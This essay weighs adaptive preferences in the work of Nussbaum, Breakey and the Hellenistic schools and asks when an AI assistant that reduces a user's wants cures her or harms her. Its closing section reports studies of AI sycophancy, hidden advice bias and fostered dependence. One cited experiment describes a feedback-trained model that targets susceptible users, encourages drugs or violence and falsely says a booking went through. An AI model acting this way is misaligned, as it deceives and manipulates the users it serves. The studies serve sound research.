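The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried about people who have learned from poverty or custom to expect very little. They judge a society by people's capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and not by how satisfied they are. Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes Vasanti, an Indian woman in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but she also thought women had to put up with it, and she had no idea that her husband was violating her rights. Another of Nussbaum's examples, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln for decades and did not protest that women earned less than men.

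Nussbaum also describes Indian village women who lived without reliable clean water and showed little anger about it. After a consciousness-raising programme, they became much more discontented and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Suppose one of them had four of her five wants met, and then came to want these three things as well. The share of her wants that were met would fall from 80% to 50%, so a system designed to maximise that share would score higher if it never told her what other villages had.

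*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which cites Sen and Nussbaum on this kind of adaptation, discusses a partial remedy in which an AI system could aim at what people would want if they were better informed. This would help the village women, at least if all they lacked was information. The remedy doesn't cover cases where a well-informed person's values change.

In *Adaptive Preference*, Baber (2007) argues that the people in Nussbaum's examples do not prefer the lives they have, and would choose something better if they knew about it and had the option. This seems right about Vasanti, who never liked being hit. But an AI system that learns from behaviour would have trouble telling a woman who is content from one who has stopped complaining.

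### Five ways to stop pursuing something

Breakey argues in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that critics of adaptive preferences treat several different psychological changes as one. He distinguishes five and defends one, which he calls Hellenistic adaptation. The last column of the table below extends his scheme to the woman who shops at night.

| Mechanism | What happens to the desire | What she might say about a coat |
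|---|---|---|
| Moral condemnation | She still has it but thinks it is wrong | "I want it, but only shallow people care about clothes." |
| Resignation | She still has it but thinks she is helpless or her wishes don't count | "I want it, but what I want never matters." |
| Hellenistic adaptation | She loses it because it wasn't making her happy | "It's a lovely coat, and I'm happier not wanting it." |
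| Sour grapes | She loses it because she has persuaded herself that the object is bad | "It's badly made." (She has never seen it.) |
| Negative habit | She still has it, under a habit of disgust and fault-finding | "Horrible colour." (She buys it when the price drops.) |

An assistant could stop her buying coats by any of these means, and for a while her purchase history would look much the same whichever it used. If she did nothing else, even the Epicurean exercise of picturing the unworn clothes might only give her a negative habit.

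Breakey chose the name because both Stoics and Epicureans saw that happiness depends on having desires one can fulfil, but the name fits them only loosely. In his definition, a person drops a desire because she is unlikely to fulfil it, or can do so only by giving up too much, and she stops preferring the thing at all. Epicurus would have tried to rid even a famous person of the desire for fame, because no amount of fame is enough. A Stoic who falls ill still prefers health, though she doesn't think her happiness depends on it.

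### Breakey's defence

Breakey's most basic argument is that people are happier without hopeless desires. They avoid the worry of trying and the disappointment of failing. Wanting can itself be uncomfortable, like an itch, and hopeless desires use up time and money that people need for other aims.

Breakey next argues that giving up a desire need not take people away from what is objectively good. Nussbaum herself accepts that adults are better off for no longer wishing they could fly. Human goods must be within human capacities, and a damaging failure can prompt someone to think about what is worth pursuing. He adds that people don't seem able to adapt to everything. People with almost no control over their lives tend to become resigned instead, which suggests that some control is a real need. If so, an AI system that detects its users growing passive should not treat this as contentment.

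Wanting less might still make for a small life. Breakey replies that the Stoics attempted difficult things but found their satisfaction in attempting them well, which bad luck couldn't take away. This reply works for an amateur violinist who will never play in a great orchestra. It is less comforting to a parent looking for a treatment for a sick child, because she wants the child to recover.

Breakey's third argument is about autonomy. He thinks Elster's exception should cover more than strict Stoic training, because someone who burns old photographs to get over a lover is also shaping her own desires. She also gains independence, since, as Epictetus said, whoever can give or withhold what you want is your master.

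Breakey also relies on the philosopher Donald Bruckner's test, under which an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, even if she formed it without thinking. Nearly everyone wants to be happy, so Breakey expects people to endorse most Hellenistic adaptation. He excludes adaptations based on mistakes. For example, Epictetus described girls who learned from the age of fourteen that men valued them only for pleasure, and who put all their hopes in their looks. Breakey thinks they would not endorse this if they knew what else could make them happy and how soon admiration fades.

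The result of the test therefore depends on how much the person knows when she reflects. Alice might endorse her new eating habits after a minute's thought, but not after seeing her blood tests.

### Which change an AI would produce

The following case extends Breakey's scheme to AI, which he doesn't discuss. Suppose a man whose knee is beyond repair keeps longing to run marathons. An AI assistant helps him take up swimming, and after a year he no longer minds missing races. This is Hellenistic adaptation, and it seems good for him.

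Suppose a lonely man pays for a companion app that tells him friends always let people down, and he stops wanting friends. This looks like sour grapes, because he has accepted a false generalisation about friends he might have made. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws on Sen and Nussbaum to argue that satisfying a preference an AI has induced is not the same as flourishing, which it links to commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. The lonely man may be satisfied, but he would find it hard to reconsider, since he now talks only to the app.

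How to classify Alice's case depends on what she now believes. If the assistant has convinced her that diet hardly affects her health, this is sour grapes too. If she still knows the risks but has given up on herself, it is resignation. Neither is Hellenistic adaptation, because she could have eaten better.

A warehouse worker earns $17 an hour and wants $20. He tells his employer's wellbeing assistant that his pay is making him miserable. It suggests that he keep a gratitude diary and asks whether money has ever made him happy for long. If he stops wanting the rise, he feels better and his employer saves about $6,000 a year. But he may have stopped because of moral condemnation (he now thinks asking is greedy), resignation (he thinks nobody would ever pay him more) or sour grapes (he thinks well-paid people are all miserable).

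Learning to want less than $20 would be sound Hellenistic adaptation for the warehouse worker only if he knew that he couldn't get $20, or could get it only by giving up too much. Perhaps another warehouse nearby pays $20, or his colleagues would join him in asking for it. An assistant that didn't mention such options would be helping him adapt to a situation he wasn't in.

Neither the Epicureans nor the Stoics would simply tell the worker to stop wanting more money. If $17 doesn't cover his food and rent, an Epicurean would call the desire necessary. In the letter about Pythocles, Seneca compares the belly to a creditor who is satisfied with little, provided he gets what he is owed. If the worker has enough and only wants to out-earn his brother-in-law, an Epicurean would call the desire empty. A Stoic could help him write to his manager while teaching him not to let his happiness depend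 on the reply.

### Love, compassion and injustice

In *The Therapy of Desire*, Nussbaum raises a further objection, which applies even when a well-informed person gives up a desire for her own sake. She argues that full Stoic or Epicurean calm requires giving up too much. Loving someone partly means needing a person one could lose, so a pupil who needs nothing outside her control can't love in that way. Compassion is also at risk, because it involves believing that something seriously bad has happened to another person. A Stoic who thinks his own poverty is no real evil has to think the same of his neighbour's. And if poverty or slavery does no real harm, there seems little reason to end it. Seneca urged masters to treat their slaves kindly and dine with them, but he did not call for abolition.

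The Stoics had a partial reply about love. In a letter about looking after his health for his wife's sake, Seneca says that a good man should live as long as he ought, not as long as he likes, and that a man who doesn't value his wife or friend enough to put off dying is self-indulgent. A Stoic can therefore accept great suffering for people he loves. It is less clear whether he may grieve for them. Seneca says in the same passage that people must indulge genuine emotions, which is hard to reconcile with removing the passions entirely.

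Epicurus said that a wise man will sometimes die for a friend. He also advised his followers to honour dead friends by thinking of them rather than lamenting. His view allows for love, but with less grief than many people would think a friend deserved.

On injustice, the Stoics can reply that justice is a virtue, so a calm person still has to oppose wrongdoing. Epictetus admired Helvidius Priscus, a senator who refused to keep quiet when the emperor Vespasian threatened to kill him. Calm may have made Helvidius harder to intimidate, and a worker who doesn't dread losing his job may ask for a rise more boldly. The Epicureans have a weaker reply, because Epicurus advised his followers to stay out of politics.

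The Stoic reply works better for someone helping the village women than for the women themselves. Klein, writing about the Stoic "indifferents", cites Nussbaum's remark that their worth is extremely difficult to determine. The women have good reason to be upset if clean water adds something to happiness, but if it adds nothing, they have lost nothing that matters to their happiness. The Stoic can still say that an official who denies them water acts unjustly, but can hardly say that he has harmed them.

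### Telling a cure from a loss

A useful first question is who gains when the desire goes. The woman who shops at night asked to lose hers, and her assistant's maker would lose commission if she did. The worker didn't ask to lose his, and his employer would save money if he did. The employer's gain is a reason to check more carefully whether the worker has lost, but it doesn't prove that he has. Both can benefit, as when a smoker quits and her health insurer pays less.

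A bad origin doesn't make the resulting desire worthless either. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich. She now loves the game, and taking it away would harm her. Similarly, if the worker has come to enjoy a modest life, nobody should try to make him miserable about his pay, though someone should tell him what other warehouses offer.

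It also matters whether what he wanted was really out of reach. The runner's knee won't recover, but a rise to $20 might be impossible for one worker to win and possible for two hundred who ask together. If an assistant talks to each worker privately, it may correctly judge that each has little chance alone and calm them one by one. Nobody is then left to ask, so the group has little chance of a rise either.

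But people can also be right to give up things they could have, such as a new coat that won't satisfy them any more than their last nine purchases did.

Finally, the person should still see accurately what she has given up. Breakey describes a woman in an illiberal society who decides that a career isn't for her. That may be sensible in her circumstances, but if she concludes that a career would be wrong for her daughters even in a freer society, she is making the fox's mistake. He therefore thinks people's adaptive preferences should count when they give or refuse consent for themselves, but not when they decide what opportunities others should have. By the same reasoning, developers shouldn't use contented workers' low expectations to judge what other workers ought to want. They could test the wellbeing assistant by asking workers who have used it what they would tell a daughter choosing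 between similar jobs at $17 and $20 an hour. Even workers who have accepted their own pay should recommend the $20 job.

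## Who may judge a desire unhealthy, and how it may be treated

Somebody has to decide when wanting less is a cure. A doctor who sets a broken leg rarely has to argue about what a healthy leg is, because the patient wants to walk and both can see whether she does. A healer of desires can't rely on such agreement. Suppose the woman who shops at night loses her craving for clothes and also stops minding when a close friend moves abroad. A Stoic might count the second change as further progress, an Aristotelian would call it damage, and a Sceptic would decline to judge.

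### What counts as a healthy soul

In *Curing the soul's ills* (Times Higher Education, 1995), a review of Nussbaum's book, Catherine Atherton notes that all the schools aimed at human flourishing while "fighting viciously about what it is and how to get there". Each claimed to teach a life according to nature, but Nussbaum explains that biology can't settle their dispute, because by "nature" they meant a life that goes well once certain obstacles are gone, and they disagreed about what such a life contains. The Stoics thought it was above all a life of reason, while Aristotle thought it also included deep ties to other people. Nussbaum says they don't disagree here about any neutral fact, so an AI maker couldn't settle the question by collecting more data about its users.

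She still thinks some standards are better justified than others. A norm of health has to respond to people's deepest needs, and a school's accounts of the disease, the cure and good friendship can support one another. This rules out a standard no human being could recognise, but the Stoic, Epicurean and Aristotelian standards all remain possible.

An AI maker could pick a school. A Stoic assistant would at least be open about its aims, and the woman could choose a different assistant if she disagreed. But this is a poor default, because most people who open an assistant to fix a spreadsheet haven't joined a school, and a grieving user might not expect to hear that she has lost nothing good.

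The maker could instead go by each user's own standard, much as Chrysippus started from the patient's view of the good. But the schools thought that the surrounding culture had spoiled people's standards along with their desires. Nussbaum counts this suspicion among their main achievements, and criticises modern moral philosophers for relying too readily on existing preferences and intuitions. She admits that her own objections to the schools may rest on preferences her culture gave her. By his own standard, a landlord who evicts families in winter might regard his guilt as a disease and want help to stop feeling it, as a woman with anorexia might with her hunger.

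A third option is a thin minimum, a short list of conditions that almost every outlook counts as bad. It might include being unable to stop something one has decided to stop, going without food or sleep, running up ruinous debts and seriously harming others. The woman's shopping probably meets the first condition, and all three schools could agree to treat it. Even this list isn't neutral, because monks fast and a strict Stoic would deny that debt can harm a good person. It also misses many of the desires that most concerned the schools, such as a lifelong craving for fame that causes none of these problems.

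The options work best together. The user's own standard can determine what to treat, the minimum can determine what the assistant should question or refuse, and a school's full standard can apply to people who have chosen that school. The minimum shouldn't be used to justify treatment nobody asked for, because a company that treated every user who fell short of it would be treating a billion people, few of whom wanted treatment.

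### Whether the pupil may argue back

Even a pupil who accepts her teacher's standard may lose the ability to question it. Nussbaum thinks this was a danger in Epicurus's Garden. In her account, the school encouraged the pupil to mistrust herself and rely on the teacher. It separated her from the city, filled her days with memorising, repeating and confessing, and denied her a fair look at rival views.

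Nussbaum concludes that all three Hellenistic schools restricted their pupils' free choice among views to some extent, and she traces this to how they diagnosed their pupils. Aristotle could let his pupils argue freely because he took only those with a good upbringing and expected discussion to lead them to sensible views. The Hellenistic teachers thought society had corrupted nearly everyone's judgement, which gave them a reason to bypass it. An AI maker that became convinced advertising had corrupted its users' wants would have the same reason to stop listening to them, even if it was right about advertising.

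She thinks the Stoics handled the problem best. They valued reasoning for its own sake, so a Stoic teacher provokes and helps but leaves the pupil to reach the conclusions, and treats the pupil's own reason as the only true authority. She also prefers the Roman Epicurean poet Lucretius to Epicurus's own school, the Garden. Lucretius was contemptuous of other schools, but he asked his reader to argue and assess for himself, because the reader had to go home to a family and a public career among people who weren't Epicureans. Users of an AI assistant are in much the same position.

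She has a different complaint about the Sceptics. Their teacher claims no authority, but the pupil gradually becomes passive, swayed by whatever argument she receives, until nobody is directing her life.

Elena Nicoli reassessed Nussbaum's reading of the Epicureans in a lecture called *The Pleasure of Knowledge*. Cassius (2018) put the lecture up for discussion on an Epicurean forum in *Responses to Nussbaum's Criticism That Epicureanism Is Not A Real Philosophy*. Its title recalls one of the Vatican Sayings, in which Epicurus says that in philosophy enjoyment comes together with learning, not after it. If understanding is itself a pleasure, an Epicurean can value it as part of a good life and not only as a treatment. This is a good reply on the value of reason, but it does less to address the pupil's freedom, since she might enjoy learning a doctrine that nobody let her question.

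In a chapter of Fish and Sanders's *Epicurus and the Epicurean Tradition* (2011), Michael Erler defends Epicurean independence more fully against an older complaint, found in Seneca, that Epicureans traced everything back to one man. Epicurus called himself his own pupil. According to Seneca, Epicurus sorted people into those who find the truth unaided, those who can follow a guide, and those who need somebody to drive them along. He put Metrodorus in the second group and Hermarchus in the third, but admired Hermarchus more for getting equally far with less natural talent. Hermarchus later led the school, so needing to be driven at first didn't keep someone a pupil for good.

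Epicurus also allowed his followers to borrow ideas from outsiders, as long as they agreed with the rest of the doctrine. Philodemus took advice on running a household from Xenophon and Theophrastus, who were not Epicureans, and said he would be more ashamed to dismiss something useful than to borrow it.

Erler shows convincingly that Epicureans could think for themselves, but his examples are mostly founders and authors, whereas Nussbaum is worried about pupils. The rule about borrowing is also less liberal than it sounds. It would exclude even a good argument that tranquillity is the wrong goal, because that argument would conflict with the doctrine. An AI maker could follow the same rule by letting its assistant cite outside experts only when they agreed with the maker.

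### Frank speech and confession

The French philosopher Michel Foucault offers another way to look at the teacher's power. Banicki explains that Foucault distinguished moral codes from the practices by which people work on themselves, and thought ancient philosophy was mainly about the practices. One of them was frank speech, or *parrhesia*. In his Berkeley lectures, *Discourse and Truth*, Foucault (1983) counts people as frank speakers only if they take a risk by telling the truth. A philosopher who criticises a tyrant therefore qualifies, but a grammar teacher who corrects a child does not, because the teacher risks nothing.

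*Foucault's Epicureanism* (Testa, 2023) traces the idea of frank speech to Foucault's reading of Epicurus and Philodemus, and places it within Foucault's longer history of confession, which connects the ancient schools with Christianity and modern forms of power. In frank speech the adviser speaks and may suffer for it, whereas in confession the person who needs help speaks, and the listener learns things that give him power over her. According to Syndicate's *Foucault's Seminars on Antiquity*, Ormand adds that medical confession, unlike frank speech, tries to uncover a truth that the person has hidden even from herself.

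The Epicureans practised frankness and something close to confession. Pupils also reported one another. An informer and a slanderer would have looked the same to an observer, but Augustin notes that the school distinguished them by motive, since the informer wanted his friend to improve and the slanderer wanted praise.

An AI assistant is much closer to a confessor than to a frank speaker. The woman tells it about the parcels and her lonely evenings, and it may infer things she hasn't said. It risks nothing by answering her, and its maker takes a risk only if the answer is bad for business.

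Nussbaum objects that Foucault regards knowledge and argument as tools of power, and she doubts he could even admit that people might become free by reasoning together. Her objection is fair, because if all persuasion is just power, it is hard to explain why a good argument against the coat is better than a sales pitch for it. But one can share her confidence in argument and still ask, with Foucault, who confesses and who keeps the notes.

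### Arguments chosen because they work

Suppose the assistant tells the woman that she will never wear the coat. Her past purchases suggest that she would wear it about twice, but "never" is more effective. She closes the app, sleeps well and is glad in the morning.

The case for allowing this is that she asked for a result and got it. Careful reasoning may also be wasted on someone who is tired or upset. Augustin thinks that arguments should fit the patient, and that remarks about a person's character, though they usually prove nothing, are relevant when the question is whether she needs treatment.

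Bernard Williams, discussing Sextus's graded arguments in the London Review of Books, denies that the comparison with medicine supports using bad arguments. Doctors are careful with strong drugs because these can have side effects. A sound argument is good medicine but not strong in that sense, and weak arguments are the ones likely to make people ill. If the woman learns to trust "I'll never wear it", for example, she may apply it next week to a suit she needs for an interview. Williams also thinks that a teacher who cared only about inner peace would mostly skip arguments, or use them just to bewilder the pupil.

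A sound argument also gives the patient some protection when the healer has misjudged her, which matters especially for AI. If the woman's only warm coat has just fallen apart, she can see that the assistant's reasons don't apply. An unsound argument picked for its effect may work on her equally well whether or not she needs a coat. Even wise teachers misjudge their pupils, as Philodemus admitted, and an assistant could do so on a much larger scale. If it had a billion users and one in a thousand asked for this kind of help, it would have a million pupils. Its maker could also test thousands of phrasings on them and keep whichever stopped the most purchases.

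Nussbaum thinks that ethical truth depends partly on people's deepest needs and desires, so a view that leaves nearly everyone miserable is probably mistaken. But she also wants an outside check, such as agreement with psychology and physics. She thinks the Epicureans weakened this check by studying nature only for the sake of calm. A company that studied its users only to learn what keeps them subscribed would weaken it similarly.

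Stories and vivid images are still permissible. Nussbaum says that where the best ancient writers used more manipulative techniques, they could generally back up the results with good arguments. This suggests that an assistant may choose among sound arguments by their likely effect and add an image to make one memorable, provided the argument still holds without the image. Under this rule, an assistant could say "you would probably wear it twice" but not "you will never wear it."

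### How an AI service differs from a school

Ancient teachers worked under conditions that limited the harm they could do. Some of these conditions also hold for an AI assistant, as the table shows.

| Condition | Hellenistic school | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The pupil chose the treatment | Usually; Philodemus's pupils said they would obey Epicurus, by whom they had chosen to live | Only if she asks for it; most people choose an assistant for other reasons |
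| She could see how the teacher lived | Yes, especially in the Garden | No; the assistant has no such life, and she sees little of what its maker does |
| She could hear rivals | Yes, in the same city, though the Garden discouraged it | Yes, within a minute, though rival assistants may share the same faults |
| She could leave | Yes | Yes, but the record of what she disclosed may stay behind |
| She knew what the teacher stood to gain | Partly; some teachers took fees, and schools wanted followers | Often not, if the maker earns money from sales or advertising |
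| Mistakes affected few people | Yes | No; one bad habit can reach millions |

An assistant does better than Epicurus's Garden on access to rivals, but worse on most other points. Its maker's motives deserve particular attention. Atherton complains that Nussbaum spends barely two pages on why a calm philosopher would treat anyone else, and says that the motive has to come from the philosophy itself. A company's motives are easier to guess, and they include the commission.

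Pupils sometimes left. Dionysius of Heraclea gave up Stoicism when a painful illness convinced him that pain mattered after all. Diogenes Laertius, an ancient biographer of the philosophers, reports that someone asked Arcesilaus, the head of Plato's Academy, why people left other schools for Epicurus but never left Epicurus. He replied that a man can become a eunuch, but a eunuch can't become a man. The joke was unfair, since Metrodorus's brother left Epicurus's school and attacked it. But it raises a serious worry that treatment might remove the desires that would have led a pupil to leave.

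### Consent from someone who will change

Unlike a patient who agrees to a knee operation, someone who agrees to a change in her desires may not keep the values she would use to judge the result. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people deciding whether to become parents can't work out beforehand how much they will value it, because the experience is new to them and may change what they care about. Choosing a full Stoic cure seems to pose the same problem.

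A woman with a craving for clothes can probably remember weeks without it, and she expects to stay much the same person after losing it, so she can consent to losing it about as well as people consent to most things. But treatment can also change desires she didn't agree to change. An assistant that cures her of wanting people to notice her clothes may also cure her of wanting a promotion, which she never mentioned.

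A person's approval after treatment can't settle the matter, because the treatment may have produced it. But she can talk to people who have had the same treatment, including some who regret it, and she can try the change before committing herself. Seneca told his friend Lucilius to spend a few days eating the cheapest food and wearing rough clothes, and to ask himself whether this was what he had feared. Lucilius could then return to his usual life and decide what he thought.

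She may also withdraw her consent halfway, for example by saying in the third week that she likes clothes and wants to stop the treatment. She may have relapsed or she may have changed her mind, and the assistant can't always tell which. If it keeps the shopping app closed until morning, as she asked that afternoon, she might miss a sale. Continuing to work on her values against her will is more serious, because she may lose the point of view from which she objects. It therefore seems reasonable to let her make a binding commitment to a blocked app, but not to the treatment.

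### Safeguards and their ancient precedents

The schools never had to design rules for a company, so matching their practices to modern safeguards is an extrapolation.

Before treatment begins, the assistant should state which standard of health it is using and describe at least one serious view that rejects it. The woman should name the desire she wants to lose and set a date for the treatment to end, and the assistant should treat anything else only if she makes a new request. Chrysippus worked from the patient's own view of the good, which supports letting her set the aim. Seneca's practice of living plainly for a few days supports a trial with an end date.

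During treatment, the assistant should try the mildest method first, following the precedent of Sextus's graded remedies. It should also save every reason it gives, so that the user or a friend can check them later. Before it tries to change something she values, it should ask her to argue for keeping that value, and then help her improve the argument. This borrows the Sceptics' skill at setting arguments against each other, but doesn't require the two sides to come out equal.

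The company that makes an assistant shouldn't earn commissions on purchases by anyone the assistant is treating. Telling the user about the commission, as an Epicurean assistant would, is a weaker safeguard. The user can't watch the company as a pupil watched a teacher, so independent auditors should run the tests with simulated shoppers and varying commissions.

The user should be able to read and delete the record of what she has told the AI, and its maker shouldn't use that record to sell her anything. Seneca reviewed his faults alone at bedtime, so self-examination doesn't require telling them to someone who keeps a record.

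Finally, the assistant should aim to make itself unnecessary. Cicero wanted people to be able to doctor their own souls. A company that measures success by daily use would have to make an exception and count it as a success when the woman stops asking for help because she no longer needs it.

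## What current AI systems do to people's wants

An assistant with these safeguards would set out to treat a desire, but most people talk to general-purpose assistants that nobody designed as therapists. These assistants can change users' opinions, make users rely on them more, or change what users want. Researchers have started to measure these effects, but they have studied opinions and reliance far more than wants.

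### Advice that leans towards the model's side

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 questions with no correct answer to six language models. The questions covered public policy, such as whether governments should cancel student debt, as well as morals, manners, software and trust in AI. The researchers made each model pick a side. Then, in a fresh conversation, a user said which side she was leaning towards and asked for help thinking it through. Every question had users leaning each way. Two other models scored the replies, and the researchers arranged the scores so that +4 meant full support for the side the tested model had picked and −4 meant full support for the other side.

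Each pair of scores gives two measures. Own influence is the average of the two scores, and measures how far the advice favours the model's side regardless of who is asking. Ask influence is half the difference between the scores, and measures how far the advice follows the user's lean. Suppose a model picks "don't cancel the debt". If its reply scores +4 for a user who agrees and +2 for one who doesn't, own influence is 3 and ask influence is 1. If the replies score +3 and −3, own influence is 0 and ask influence is 3.

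On public policy, the models differed widely:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | Amplify the user |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | Amplify the user |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | Amplify the user |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | Override the user |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | Abstain |
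| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | Abstain |

"Override" is a strong word for what Grok did on average. Its two figures imply a score of about 2.9 for users who agreed with its pick and 0.1 for users who didn't, so it usually withheld support from the second group without arguing hard against them. It did override people on some questions, such as student debt, where all six of its replies began with "No" whichever way the user leaned.

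When the researchers made the two models that abstained choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. All six models could argue either side at nearly full strength when a user asked, so the differences in their advice probably come from training and not from a lack of ability. The models favoured their own side more than four times as strongly on moral questions as on policy questions.

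The models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when she leaned against the model's pick, and in 16% when she leaned towards it. About 85% of the critical replies didn't mention that the model had a view. Sonnet mentioned having a view in 42% of its critical replies, and Grok in 1%.

An assistant that amplifies whatever the user brings is a flatterer in Philodemus's sense. One that overrides her resembles an Epicurean teacher who thinks he knows better, but it lacks his frankness. One that abstains leaves the judgement to her, as a Stoic teacher would, but a Stoic would also help her test it. A Sceptic would argue against whichever side she leaned towards. An assistant that did this would have a strongly negative ask influence, and none of the six models behaved like that on policy.

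The study measured only the advice, not its effect on users, because no real users received it. It also used only one English wording for each type of request. A user who asks a second question, or doesn't say which way she leans, might get different advice.

### Handing over a judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. A language model rated each conversation for several risks, so researchers didn't have to read private messages. One risk was "value judgement distortion", in which a user leaves moral judgements to the AI, whose values may replace the user's own.

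In typical cases, a user described a quarrel with a partner and asked "am I wrong?" The AI called the partner toxic or manipulative and told the user to leave, without asking what she valued in a relationship. Users nearly always asked for such verdicts and rarely disputed them. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean at least 10,000 severe cases.

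These figures count conversations in which distortion could happen. Sharma and colleagues found no case in the main sample where it clearly did. Their method could detect a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed completely, like Bob after his conversion, would have nothing to complain about, so this result is weak evidence that users' values stayed the same.

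The researchers also examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having judged or acted against their own values, partly because regret was one of those signs. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect regret that users already feel, but not changes that users haven't noticed.

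Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering users if it replaces their values with its own. A Stoic would largely agree, but Epicurus's Garden would fall short of this standard because its pupils promised to obey him.

### Flattery

Researchers call an AI sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them more than it should. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also had 800 participants discuss a real quarrel of their own with an AI that was either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, participants who talked to the sycophantic AI were about one point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to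 make amends. These participants also rated the AI's answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again.

Warning people about a sycophantic chatbot may not reduce its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, gave 2,610 people a sycophantic chatbot and showed some of them a banner saying it might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but it did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

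This supports Ashton and Franklin's view that manipulation needn't be covert. It also suggests that an assistant wouldn't protect the woman who shops at night just by admitting that it tends to agree with her.

Both experiments mainly measured people's opinions about a quarrel. Willingness to apologise is closer to a want, but people reported it right after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

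### Relying on the assistant

Reliance takes longer to develop. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial that assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those given an AI discussed personal problems with it in twelve sessions. The gap between people's inclination to seek advice from friends and family and from the AI was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with others.

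The topic of a conversation matters as well as its tone. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day experiment that assigned people to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with an AI. At the end, the odds of preferring an AI for discussing personal matters were three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, after adjustment for people's initial preferences.

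These changes in preference needn't involve any new desire. Someone may come to prefer the bus to the train without wanting to travel more. But an Epicurean would still worry, because friends were part of the treatment. An assistant that makes friends seem less satisfying would weaken the friendships that are supposed to keep empty desires in check.

People may also choose sycophantic AI. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three unlabeled styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them than that it gave the most useful advice.

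### Wanting it more and enjoying it less

The best evidence about desire itself comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

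The researchers tested whether "wanting" and "liking" would separate, as Berridge and Robinson had found in rats. On average they did. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, because people had tired slightly of the warm versions and grown fonder of the cold ones. Yet people became sadder each week about ending their conversations, and this sadness grew a little faster with the warmer versions. After a month, people who had used a warm version were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used a cold one. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this inclination.

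Wanting and liking rose together in 45% of the participants, but in 23%, wanting rose while liking fell. Some people in the second group had used the cold versions, so the warm versions didn't cause every case. Kirk and colleagues estimated that one extra person would come to want the AI more while liking it less for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate rose to one for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm version instead of political topics with a cold one.

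Sadness at the end of a conversation is an imperfect measure of wanting. It rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI, and people can be sad that something is ending without wanting much more of it. The question about future companionship is a better measure, although it measured intentions rather than behavior. The researchers also offered people extra time to say goodbye, and 44% took it.

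The warm versions made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health. An Epicurean applying the test in Vatican Saying 71 would be suspicious of the new want, because people who got what they wanted were no better off and people who lost it were sad. The Epicurean would also look for a false belief behind the want. One candidate is the belief that AI systems are conscious, which people who used the warm versions became about 5 points more inclined to hold. The experiment can't show whether this belief produced the desire for company.

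The result also matters to researchers who want AI to have no incentive to change people. Developers often train models on people's reactions to single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. This training does not reward a model for what users want a month later, yet it may still favour a warm manner that changes those wants. Removing the incentive to change people would not remove this side effect.

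### Training on users' approval

An earlier experiment shows how training could make a system target susceptible people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users were tempted by drugs or violence and rated the model highly when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged only them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language barely detected the change.

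The researchers then tried to prevent this. Mixing in safety training improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Having another model filter out harmful conversations worked better, except in a booking task. The booking software often failed, and the model had learned to say that it had booked the trip anyway. With the filter in place, it stopped lying and began to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The model was working to reduce a want it couldn't satisfy, or in Breakey's terms, teaching its users sour grapes.

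Because these users were simulated, the experiment shows what training can produce, not how often it does so. Later evidence from real users is mixed. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues examined suggest that people do reward some conversations that put their judgement at risk. The same researchers had a preference model, a system that scores possible replies during training, choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that invited users to hand over their judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring reply did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. That is better than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but it also means that this part of the training did little to discourage such replies.

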